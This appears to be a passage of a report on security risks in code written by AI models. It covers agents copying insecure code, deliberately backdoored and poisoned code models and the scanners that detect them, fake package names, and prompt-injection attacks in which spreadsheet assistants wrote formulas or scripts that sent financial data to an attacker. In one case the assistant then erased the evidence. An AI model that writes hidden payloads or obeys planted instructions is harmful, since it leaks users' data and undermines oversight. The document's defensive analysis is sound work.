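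The effect was much larger when agents had to rely on the existing code. In the second experiment, the researchers removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory flaw. They chose 20 cases in which the project contained similar code elsewhere, and made that code either secure or insecure. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and the known attack failed. Across five models, including the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate was on average 35.4 percentage points lower with insecure examples. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%. In one case, it included a size check only when a neighbouring file had one to copy.

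Twenty cases from five projects are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers selected them because a close example existed. But the effect went in the same direction for every model, and only the example changed within each pair. In the web applications, agents mainly repeated weaknesses relevant to the task, and unrelated insecure code made little consistent difference.

Instructions changed how strongly the agents followed the examples. An instruction to follow the project's style widened the gap between secure and insecure examples in the C and C++ projects to 39–55 points. With a warning not to copy bugs or a reminder about security, the gap was still 11–32 points. In the web applications, the warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of good examples, which suggests that it made agents rely less on all existing code, not just the bad parts.

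The researchers then asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A separate request to look for bugs therefore seems worthwhile, though it won't catch everything. When asked for explanations, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

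This makes a bad procedure in a shared library more concerning, but it also means that a few carefully checked examples may improve what the model writes next. The organisation should fix any known flaws in stored procedures before giving them to the model as examples, since telling the model to be careful is less effective.

### Getting models to write safer code

Patir and colleagues group techniques for reducing security flaws in generated code by when developers use them. Developers can add security advice or examples to the prompt, train the model on secure code, block certain output while the model writes, or check the finished code and have the model repair it.

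A reminder is the easiest to try. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code to every task and reran four agents:

| Model | Functional and secure, no reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The share of programs that worked changed by at most 3.2 points, so for three of the models the reminder greatly improved security with almost no loss of functionality. However, it made little difference to information exposure, because a general request for security doesn't specify which data to withhold.

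Reminders were less reliable on short tasks. In Kadam's tests on CWEval, a single request with a quality instruction raised the share of code that was both functional and secure by 11 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 1 to 9 points for the other three. The smaller drops could be chance. A reminder is therefore worth including, but users can't assume that it worked.

More elaborate prompts can help further. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected ordinary Python requests that had led models to write flawed code. Even when the prompt asked for secure code and named the weakness to avoid, a scanner found flaws in 23% of the new programs, and 12.7% of programs were flawed but passed their functional tests. Software then rewrote the general instructions given to the model, tried them on many such requests and kept the versions that led to fewer scanner warnings,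 which reduced the rate of flaws by up to 48%. The 23% isn't a typical rate, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble, and all these results depend on one scanner.

Repairing code after a scan has a cost that scanner results alone don't reveal. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues tested two small models that an organisation could run on its own hardware. When Bandit found a problem, the model had to fix it:

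| Model | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No Bandit warnings | 9.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Functional | 57.4% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 3.0% | 17.8% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | No Bandit warnings | 5.0% | 59.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | Functional | 72.3% | 37.6% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | Both | 2.0% | 25.7% |

The repairs roughly halved the number of working programs but increased the number that both worked and had no warnings. When the models reviewed their own code without a scanner, the share of programs that worked and passed a second scanner fell from about 20% to 8% for one model and from 22% to 12% for the other. The changes are more informative than the absolute rates because the researchers chose tasks that tend to produce warnings and used another model to judge whether the code worked.

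Kadam made the broadest comparison, reviewing 628 studies and then running new tests. Many studies give a technique an unfair advantage by letting it call the model several times and comparing it with a single attempt. Kadam therefore compared techniques with a simple alternative called best-of-n. In best-of-n, the model writes several versions of the program, software discards those that fail the tests supplied with the task, and a scanner picks the remaining version with the fewest serious warnings.

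Kadam ran 66 techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B, and 29 of them were meant to improve security. Compared with best-of-n with about four attempts, 23 of the 29 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector, but only six produced more programs that were both functional and secure. None of those six gains was large enough to rule out chance. Most of the security techniques seem better at reducing detector warnings than at stopping attacks, though larger models might respond differently.

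Best-of-n worked fairly well. With four attempts, it raised the functional and secure rate on BaxBench by about 7 points for three open models. The gain for Claude Opus 5.5 was 2 points, which could be chance. Repeatedly sending scanner warnings back to the model reduced security warnings per thousand lines by 61–65% compared with a single attempt, but it was not clearly better than best-of-n on tests that used actual attacks. Fine-tuning gave similarly small gains. Kadam sensibly advises developers to use security tests, not warning counts, to decide whether code is safe enough to release.

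The strongest result on short tasks came from letting the model run its code. In the CWEval table above, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini rose from 60.5% to 91.6% when it worked as an agent with files and a command line. Patir and colleagues attribute this to better software construction rather than better knowledge of security. On BaxBench's larger applications, the agent reached only 41.8%. Dummy data like OpenSAFELY's would let an author model run its code without seeing real records.

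### A short procedure in a confined executor

Most of these benchmarks concern programs that strangers can attack, often web services. A flaw in such a program causes harm only if an attacker can get suitable input to the program and the program has access to something worth taking or changing. A procedure that runs once in a sandbox may meet neither condition.

The surname search at the start of this section is dangerous on a public website because an attacker could try thousands of inputs, learn from each response and eventually read every record. If a clinician who is already allowed to see every patient runs the same line once, with read-only access and no network connection, the flaw gives them no additional access. The line is still worth fixing, especially because the search fails on names with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien.

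Confinement also removes some kinds of flaw almost completely. The bird-strike program can't make a request to a forbidden destination if its sandbox blocks all requests. It is written in JavaScript, which manages memory automatically, so its own code doesn't have the memory errors common in C, though the browser that runs it could. More generally, permissions narrow enough to contain hostile code will also contain code with accidental flaws.

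Running a procedure privately doesn't always keep attackers away, because the data may come from outside. A company that processes CVs or invoices runs its program on files written by strangers, so an attacker can try to exploit a flaw by submitting a malicious file, without direct access to the program. If the program runs only once, the attacker has to guess how the code works and may get only one attempt, without seeing the result. This is much harder than attacking a service but still possible, particularly if many companies' models tend to write the same flawed line.

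Reusing a procedure increases the risk from any flaw in it. The procedure may process thousands of outside files, which gives an attacker more chances to exploit the flaw. Somebody may also later connect it to a public form, and a flaw that hardly mattered in the original setting could then expose every record. An organisation therefore needs to check a procedure again when its users, inputs or permissions change, even if the code stays the same.

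None of the benchmarks directly measures the risk for ordinary data work. CWEval is probably the closest because its tasks are short. In Kadam's tests, about a quarter of the programs Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for CWEval either didn't work or failed a security test. But CWEval's tasks involve operations where security mistakes are likely, so a program that only counts and sorts should have fewer flaws.

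The benchmark results are most worrying for procedures that send data out. Suppose a clinic asks for a program that emails appointment reminders, and the program includes the reason for each visit. This exposes private information without any attacker, and the sandbox may allow the email. Agents almost never prevented this kind of exposure in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where the specification didn't say what to withhold. The clinic can state in the request that a reminder may contain only a name, a date and a place. Giving the program only those three columns is safer still, because then even a badly written program can't reveal a diagnosis.

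## Hidden payloads and backdoors

If a clinic's reminder program emails patients' diagnoses, the patients suffer the same harm whether the model that wrote it made a mistake or did it on purpose. But if it was deliberate, the model may also have disguised the harmful behaviour as ordinary code and done the same in other procedures the clinic uses.

Harm can come from four places, and reading the procedure helps with some more than others:

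| Source of harm | Where it is | Who caused it | What a reader of the procedure can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw | The procedure | Nobody on purpose | The weak code |
| Hidden payload | The procedure | The author model, or someone who steered it | The harmful code, if the reader recognises it |
| Model backdoor | The author model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Someone who tampered with the training | Only the code the model has written so far |
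| Poisoned dependency | A package of outside code that the procedure imports | Whoever published the package | Only the package's name |

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a model backdoor. Researchers train a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" and to ignore any wrong answer the user suggests. In some of the training examples, they add a short phrase to the question and train the model to accept the wrong answer instead. The phrase is the *trigger*, and the misbehaviour it switches on is the *payload*. A model with a working backdoor accepts nearly every wrong suggestion when the phrase appears, but otherwise still answers about 88% of questions correctly, the same as before, so an ordinary test wouldn't reveal the change.

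An attacker can also poison a model without using a trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from poisoning in which the model writes the attacker's vulnerable code only when a trigger appears. A model poisoned without a trigger writes that code whenever a user asks for the relevant kind of program, which affects more users but also gives them more chances to notice.

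Organisations that host their own model face a further risk. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can put ordinary malware in a model's files, so that loading the model runs harmful code. Malware scanners can look for such code, but they can't find a behaviour that the model has learned.

### When the same line could be either

Yan and colleagues describe a model completing a function that displays a web page. A clean model calls the web framework's usual function, which makes text from strangers safe to display, while a poisoned model calls a similar function that skips this protection. Both versions are valid code and suit the task, but the poisoned model's version lets an attacker run code in other people's browsers.

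A careless programmer or a clean model could write the same unsafe line. Even if the model understands security, that wouldn't settle whether it wrote the line deliberately. Patir and colleagues found that models often break rules they can explain, and agents also copy insecure code from neighbouring files.

Evidence of intent has to come from somewhere else. Investigators can request the same program many times, with and without a suspected trigger, and compare how often the weak line appears. A large difference shows that the model associates the trigger with the weakness, but not that anyone intended it to. Records of how the developer trained the model could help more, but users seldom have them.

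The user should fix the line in either case. That may be enough if it was a mistake, but if it was a payload, every stored procedure from the same model is suspect, and so are the results of past runs. Since a user usually can't tell which it was, it makes sense to base the amount of checking on the harm a procedure could do if it were hostile, not on a guess about the model's motives.

### Thompson's argument

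The classic argument about hidden payloads concerns compilers, which translate the source code that people write into the executable that a computer runs. Ken Thompson, known for his work on the Unix operating system, made it in a lecture when he received the Turing Award. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horse, meaning harmful code inside a program that seems useful. His argument has four premises, lettered here to keep them apart from the four premises about author models:

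Premise A: People check a program by reading its source code, but the computer runs the executable.

Premise B: A compiler can put behaviour into an executable that isn't in the source code.

Premise C: A compiler can put the same behaviour into later versions of itself.

Other tools that process programs can also insert backdoors, and the closer the tool is to the hardware, the harder the backdoor is to find.

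Conclusion: Reading source code can't protect you from untrusted code.

To support premise B, Thompson described a change he had made to a compiler for the programming language C. When the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, the resulting program accepted both the correct password and another that Thompson knew. The login program's source code looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change.

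Premise C removes that chance. The C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the current compiler to build the next one. Thompson first showed that a compiler can pass on harmless information this way. Programmers have to specify once which number represents a certain character. After that, they can delete the number from the source code, because the executable already contains it and supplies it to each new version. Thompson's second change used the same principle to insert both changes whenever someone rebuilt the compiler, so he could remove them from the source code.

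Premise D is plausible but has less support, because Thompson demonstrated the attack only on a compiler. He named assemblers, loaders and processor microcode as other possible targets.

In "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." His premises don't support a conclusion that strong, because they show that reading the source code isn't enough, but not that every other check must fail.

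### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed such a check from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler, the source code of its *parent* (the compiler that supposedly built it), and a second compiler from elsewhere. There are three steps:

1. Use the second compiler to compile the parent's source code.
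2. Use the result to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. Compare this new executable with the suspect one, bit by bit.

The second compiler translates code differently, so the copy of the parent built in step 1 will differ from the original parent. But both come from the same source code, so they should behave the same way and produce identical files when they compile the same code. If the suspect compiler contains an addition that isn't in its source code, the files in step 3 will differ.

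Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted compiler. The proof assumes that the second compiler contains nothing hidden that would affect this test, though it may be slow or even malicious in other ways. The suspect compiler must also always produce the same output from the same input.

A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code. The source code itself could contain something harmful, so someone still has to read it. But this is a strong reply to Thompson because it makes reading the source code worthwhile again.

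### What applies to author models

Premise B applies here too. An author model turns a request into a program much as a compiler turns source code into an executable. The model can add things that nobody requested, so a harmless request is no evidence that the program is harmless.

Premise A mostly doesn't carry over, because an author model outputs source code. A reviewer can read the same procedure the executor will run, whereas the Unix users in Thompson's example would have had to examine an executable. This is a considerable advantage for procedures that import no outside code, provided someone reads them.

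Wheeler's method doesn't work on a language model. Source code determines what a correct executable must do, but a request in English leaves many choices open. Two honest models, or the same model asked twice, will usually write different programs, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

However, the executor often includes a compiler or interpreter, and Thompson's whole argument applies to those. TACIT, for example, relies on the Scala compiler to reject programs that would reveal secrets. Someone who corrupted that compiler could defeat the protection without changing the procedure.

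### Models that researchers trained to misbehave

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave models backdoors (summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and exploitable code when it stated the next. The trigger led to up to five times more vulnerabilities. None of the three kinds of safety training the researchers tried reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings, training the models against examples of their bad behaviour made them better at recognising the exact trigger, so tests with similar prompts were less likely to expose them.

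The experiment shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor. Because the researchers controlled the training, it isn't evidence that models develop backdoors by themselves or that many released models have them.

An outside attacker would first have to get poisoned text into a model's training data. Researchers had assumed that this text must make up a certain percentage of the data, which would make poisoning large models impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger.

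At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. In smaller experiments that fine-tuned finished models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their percentage of the data.

This makes poisoning look more practical, but the backdoors were simple. They made models write gibberish, switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. None made models write faulty code. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from early training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The strongest current models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters. The study therefore doesn't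 show that 250 documents could make a commercial model write bad code.

### Looking for a backdoor

Users can't try every possible trigger, so a useful test can't depend on knowing the trigger in advance. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for models whose weights anyone can download. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data and searches them for recurring phrases. It then tests whether any of these phrases changes the model's internal activity in ways typical of a trigger, and finally whether the best candidates change the model's answers.

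Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply, and it flagged no clean models. It also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code after a trigger. This kind of backdoor matters most here, but six models is a small sample. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because parts of the phrase or altered versions of it often activate the backdoor too. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make the trigger more precise.

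Backdoored models may also memorise less than the scanner needs. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They instead train a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. For all eight backdoored models they tested, the method ranked prompts related to the trigger well above chance. This gives an investigator good prompts to examine but doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. None of the eight backdoors was for writing insecure code.

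Triggers that depend on meaning are particularly hard to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the situation that triggers it, such as a certain year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

All three approaches need access to a model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Yan and colleagues' scanner, CodeScan, only needs to send requests to the model. It has the model complete many harmless programs and looks for a code structure that keeps recurring. Another model then judges whether that structure contains a particular vulnerability. In tests on 117 models, CodeScan detected poisoning with over 97% accuracy, whether or not the attack used a trigger. But the user has to choose which vulnerabilities to look for, and the tests covered only three.

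CodeScan also raised a false alarm in 7.4% of its checks on clean models. If one model in 100 were poisoned, that rate would produce about seven false alarms for every real case. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but weak evidence that someone tampered with it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive terms

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that was released for general use. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks. It added 121 descriptions of who the code was for, all irrelevant to the tasks, and ran each combination five times. Another model rated the security of the code.

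Without any added description, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike reports as a relative increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

DeepSeek may have trained the model to sabotage certain users, but CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have led it to associate these groups with bad things, which affected its code as a side effect. Researchers call such effects *emergent misalignment*. The same pattern could also arise without political training if the training data contained worse code near these terms. CrowdStrike's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

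Chance and measurement error may account for part of the difference. Each description produced 250 programs, so about 48 would be vulnerable at the original rate, compared with 68 in the Tibet result. Among 121 descriptions, one gap of this size might be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain similar results for several related terms. A model rated the code, and it correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of the 85 samples that a person also rated. Its errors would create a false difference only if they were more common for some descriptions than for others.

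Even if the effect is entirely real, a reviewer who found a vulnerable program for the Tibetan system couldn't tell whether the word "Tibet" had caused the vulnerability. At these rates, about seven in ten such programs would probably have been vulnerable anyway (19 ÷ 27.2).

CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. This is a mild counterpart to Thompson's premise C, because R1 seems to have passed a tendency to the smaller model through its output. A developer who trains a small local model on a larger model's answers may copy the larger model's biases along with its skill.

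A user can reduce this risk by leaving the organisation's name, location and purpose out of the request, since a program to sort invoices can be written without those details.

### Packages that don't exist

Author models often import packages from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), but they sometimes invent a package name. If an attacker has registered a harmful package under that name, the user's computer may download and run it. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*. The attacker doesn't need to influence the model, and the procedure can look harmless.

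*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often five commercial and open models from 2025 and 2026 invent packages. Across 199,840 responses to programming questions, the models invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. A 2024 study that used the same questions found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best open models have therefore improved greatly, while commercial models have hardly changed.

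All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' models. There is little sign that many attackers do this. Of 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 (about 1%) within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware, but others may have been harmless or registered by defenders. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, with no detectable effect on registrations. However, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

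Checking that a package exists won't catch a malicious one that an attacker has already published. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested models that run locally and found that half of the suspicious names were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Their second check considers details such as the package's registry record.

For most data work, an organisation can avoid the problem by letting procedures import only packages from an approved list. The bird-strike program needed no packages. The organisation should also prevent the executor from installing new packages, since a harmful one can run code during installation, before the procedure starts.

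### Which payloads confinement stops

How well confinement works against a payload depends on the kind of harm:

| What the payload does | What confinement achieves |
|---|---|
| Sends records to an outside server | Stops it if the procedure has no network access |
| Deletes or changes stored records | Stops it if the procedure has read-only access |
| Leaves a weakness for an attacker to use later | Makes it mostly harmless while outsiders can't reach the procedure or supply its data |
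| Puts private details in a message that the procedure may send | Stops it only if the executor also tracks where data goes |
| Changes the answer | Doesn't stop it |

The experiments on code-writing models mostly measured added vulnerabilities, which matter much less in a confined procedure than on a public website.

Confinement does not stop a payload that changes the program's answer. Thompson's altered login program accepted a password it should have rejected, and it did so without sending any data out. A payload in the insurer's program could approve a drug for patients who don't qualify. The program would read only the charts it was allowed to and return an ordinary "yes" or "no", so even an executor that satisfied non-interference perfectly would let it run.

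Checks on the result can catch this kind of payload if the correct answer is available from another source. In the bank-statement system, comparing the result with the printed total would expose a missing holding, whether a mistake or a payload had removed it. The insurer has no printed total, so it would have to check a sample of decisions against the patients' charts. The sample could easily miss a payload that affected only a few patients.

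## Formula injection in spreadsheets

The simplest way to stop a procedure from sending records to an outsider is to block its network access. This is easy for a program in a browser sandbox but awkward for a spreadsheet, because several ordinary spreadsheet functions are designed to contact the internet.

A spreadsheet cell can hold a number, some text or a formula, which is a small program. If a cell's contents start with an equals sign, the spreadsheet usually evaluates them as a formula automatically. The formula can read other cells in the workbook. Some functions load a picture or a table from a web address by sending a request to a server, and that request can contain data from the cells. For example, a formula that appears to fetch a logo can also send a sales forecast to the server.

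In *formula injection*, also known as CSV injection, an attacker supplies text that a spreadsheet evaluates as a formula. The text usually arrives in a CSV file, a plain text file in which each line is a row and commas separate the values. Suppose a clinic's website has a contact form, and each week a receptionist downloads the messages as a CSV file and opens it in a spreadsheet. If a stranger has typed a formula into the surname field, the spreadsheet may run it on the receptionist's computer, in the same sheet as the patients' messages.

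Formula injection has a similar cause to SQL injection. A CSV file stores names, numbers and formulas all as characters, so nothing in the file marks which cells are meant as instructions. The problem has been documented since at least 2014, the date of an article cited in MITRE's *CWE-1236*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Willison (2017), in *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection*, called it "horrifying" that formulas in an imported file could silently send the rest of a sheet to an outside address, in Google Sheets as well as Excel.

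Formula injection can also affect an organisation that confines its procedures well. A hospital could run a model-written export program in a perfect sandbox, and the program could do exactly what the hospital asked. But if a patient's message contains a formula, the exported file will contain it too. The spreadsheet program that opens the file can then execute the formula outside the sandbox, and nobody may have thought to confine that program. A functional test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the exported text matches the stored text exactly.

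### Which spreadsheets are affected

Karl, Bettels and colleagues (2025), in *Comma Separated Vulnerabilities*, examined eight spreadsheet applications for functions that an attacker could misuse. They presented the work at WOOT, a conference on attack techniques. Their results list Excel twice because its online and desktop versions differ:

| Application | Can join a range of cells | Makes web requests | Can run other code |
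|---|---|---|---|
| Excel (online) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Excel (desktop) | Yes | Yes | On Windows only |
| LibreOffice | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenOffice | No | Yes | No |
| Google Sheets | Yes | No | No |
| Zoho Sheets | Yes | No | No |
| Apple Numbers | Yes | No | No |
| OnlyOffice | Yes | No | No |
| Airtable | No | No | No |

Joining cells lets one formula collect many values. Google Sheets has functions that load outside data, so the "no" for web requests there probably means that these functions don't run without permission. Google's *Learn more about Import functions* explains that a warning banner appears when someone first adds one, and that an editor has to click to allow access.

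Warnings are weak protection here. Karl and colleagues found them unclear, and point out that users are likely to trust a file from their own organisation's software. The receptionist has downloaded the same kind of file every Friday, so a warning about it may seem like a nuisance.

The researchers also checked four Java libraries for writing CSV files, and none protected against formula injection. An author model that uses one of them would have to add the protection itself.

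Karl and colleagues built a tool called CSVScan to see whether developers do this. It finds data that users can enter into an application's database, then checks whether any of it reaches a CSV export. They identified 107 open-source applications and could analyse 45. In eight, text or numbers from users reached an export. Four of the eight, or about 9% of the 45 analysed, were vulnerable in a realistic situation, where an ordinary user could attack someone with higher privileges. The other four either had only one kind of user or let an attacker enter only a number. The sample included only open-source Java projects that the tool could analyse, so the rate in commercial software could be quite different.

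### Who should fix it

Google does not treat formula injection through its own CSV exports as a bug. In *CSV formula injection*, Google argues that CSV files are just text, that only some programs evaluate formulas in them, and that the program opening the file should deal with the risk, as Excel does by displaying a warning.

Formula injection is hard to prevent when exporting a file, because the exporting software doesn't know which spreadsheet will open it. MITRE accepts that no perfect solution exists, since spreadsheets behave differently. Its list of risky characters at the start of a cell includes the minus sign, which also begins every negative number. The usual protection is to put an apostrophe before risky text so that the spreadsheet reads it as text, but other software may then treat the apostrophe as part of a person's name.

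The protection may not last either. xxgreg (2021) reported in *Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel* that Excel removes some of the protective characters when a user saves the file. A colleague who opens the saved copy could then be exposed even though the exporter applied the protection correctly.

However, the clinic's website, which exports the file, can identify the surname as a stranger's input. A spreadsheet program that opens the finished file can't distinguish a stranger's formula from an accountant's, so it can only disable both or ask the user. MITRE accordingly places the weakness in the exporting software. It rates changing the exported text as moderately effective and blocking formulas in untrusted files as of limited effectiveness, because blocking often depends on users opening files safely.

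Google is probably right that only the spreadsheet can solve the problem completely, by reading every imported cell as text unless the user chooses otherwise. Until spreadsheets do this by default, an exporter that leaves formulas untouched exposes people to a risk it could have reduced. *CSV Injection*, kingthorin's guide for the software security foundation OWASP, warns that checking only the start of a user's text isn't enough, because a comma or quotation mark later in the text can start a new cell. It therefore recommends sanitizing every field in the file, including its quotation marks.

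An organisation that writes its own procedures can often avoid the argument by not using CSV. Excel's own file format records whether a cell holds text or a formula, so a procedure can mark every value from outside as text.

### When an assistant writes the formula

AI assistants in spreadsheets have opened a route in which the attacker's text isn't a formula at all. It is a prompt injection, written in ordinary language for the assistant to read:

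| | Formula injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker plants | A formula | Instructions in ordinary language |
| What acts on it | The spreadsheet | The language model |
| Does it work every time? | Usually, with the same program and settings | It depends on the model and the wording |
| Main defence | Make the spreadsheet read it as text | Limit what a misled model can do |

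Prompt injection can lead to formula injection. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a table of industry statistics, perhaps in white text on a white background. A user copies the table into a workbook and asks an AI assistant to compare it with the company's own figures. The assistant reads the hidden instructions and follows them by writing a formula. The spreadsheet evaluates this formula like any other, which sends some of the company's figures to the attacker.

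Reading imported cells as text doesn't prevent this, because the planted instructions are already text. Protections against macros, the scripts that spread viruses through office documents, don't help either. PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* notes that these protections scan for dangerous code, so they miss instructions written as ordinary words in a cell. These instructions can arrive through sources such as vendors' templates, customer records with free-text fields, and services that turn incoming emails into rows.

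Here the assistant is the author model and the spreadsheet is the executor. The assistant normally reads the whole workbook, so Premise 1 fails even without an attacker.

PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, has published demonstrations of attacks on three products. In each demonstration, a user with a confidential financial model imports a table from an outside source and makes an ordinary request.

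### Claude for Excel

PromptArmor tested Anthropic's Excel assistant in November 2025, when it was in private beta. The assistant could write formulas, and it asked for permission before editing. PromptArmor's *CellShock* shows that the permission request described the edit only as adding a visualisation by setting a range of cells. The user couldn't see the formula. Once the user approved, the formula requested an image from the attacker's server, and that request contained a summary of the financial model, including revenue projections, margins and cash flow growth.

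Excel can warn users before a workbook contacts an outside service. It did not warn the user in this case because they had created the workbook on their own computer. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which Excel doesn't warn users, such as when the user has marked the file as trusted.

In some runs, the assistant checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated the blank as an error and replaced it with an ordinary chart. The data had already been sent out, and the replacement erased the evidence in the cell.

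At launch, Anthropic's help page *Claude for Excel* reported that the company's own tests had found ways to make the assistant leak sensitive information through formulas. The page already listed the function that loads images among the risky functions that users could approve. The approval step therefore covered the right function, but it didn't give users enough information to refuse.

After PromptArmor reported the attack, Anthropic added a warning for formulas that can contact the network. When PromptArmor retested the product on 24 November, the warning sometimes didn't appear and sometimes showed only part of the formula. The new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, was much more resistant to the planted instructions, but the attack still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which users could select. PromptArmor later reported that Anthropic had introduced a red warning that shows the full formula.

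The product is now generally available, and Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* still tells people to use it only with trusted spreadsheets. This advice is hard to follow because invoices and imported data usually come from somebody else. An earlier version of the help page gave the same advice but also suggested asking the assistant to copy line items from an invoice or convert imported CSV data to the user's own format.

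### Ramp's Sheets AI

Ramp's Sheets AI is a separate online spreadsheet with a built-in assistant. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes nearly the same attack, except that this assistant inserted formulas without asking for approval. The malicious formula sent confidential figures from the user's financial model to the attacker's server.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Ramp on 19 February 2026. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and said the report had arrived while the company was moving between disclosure programmes. Two days later, Ramp said it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor doesn't describe the fix, so customers can't tell from its account whether Ramp now blocks such formulas or asks for approval.

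### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

OpenAI's assistant for Google Sheets could do more damage because it could run scripts as well as write formulas. The scripts used Apps Script, Google's language for automating its office software, and ran with the permissions the user had given the extension. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes how the planted text led the assistant to run an external script.

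The script sent the user's financial model to the attacker's server. It then followed links in the stolen data to other workbooks until it had taken 12. PromptArmor also showed that a script could cover the assistant's sidebar with an attacker-controlled copy that could ask the user for a password.

The user had turned off automatic edits, which is supposed to make the assistant ask before it acts, but the script ran anyway. Clicking the stop button didn't stop a script that had already started.

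PromptArmor reported this to OpenAI on 8 May 2026 and received an automated reply. After two more attempts to get an answer, it published its findings later that month, when the extension had over 185,000 downloads. A member of OpenAI's security team then said that the report had been missed in the disclosure process. OpenAI removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code, which it said should eliminate the risk to users of the extension, and began to reconsider how it isolates the product.

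OpenAI's public guidance still barely covers the danger. The July 2026 version of *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* advises people to review formulas and changed cells before relying on them, but doesn't mention prompt injection. Such a review can catch a wrong total, but it comes too late to stop a formula that contacts a server as soon as it is entered.

### How often this happens

The three demonstrations show that these attacks were possible. In each one, data reached a server that shouldn't have had it, and the vendor then changed its product. The demonstrations also show exactly which protection failed, which helps a designer more than a general warning about prompt injection.

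The three reports can't establish how likely an attack is to succeed. PromptArmor chose the planted text, the workbook and the user's request, and doesn't report how many attempts failed. The result also depends on the model, and differed between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in making the danger appear great, though the vendors' fixes suggest they took the findings seriously. None of the reports describes a real victim.

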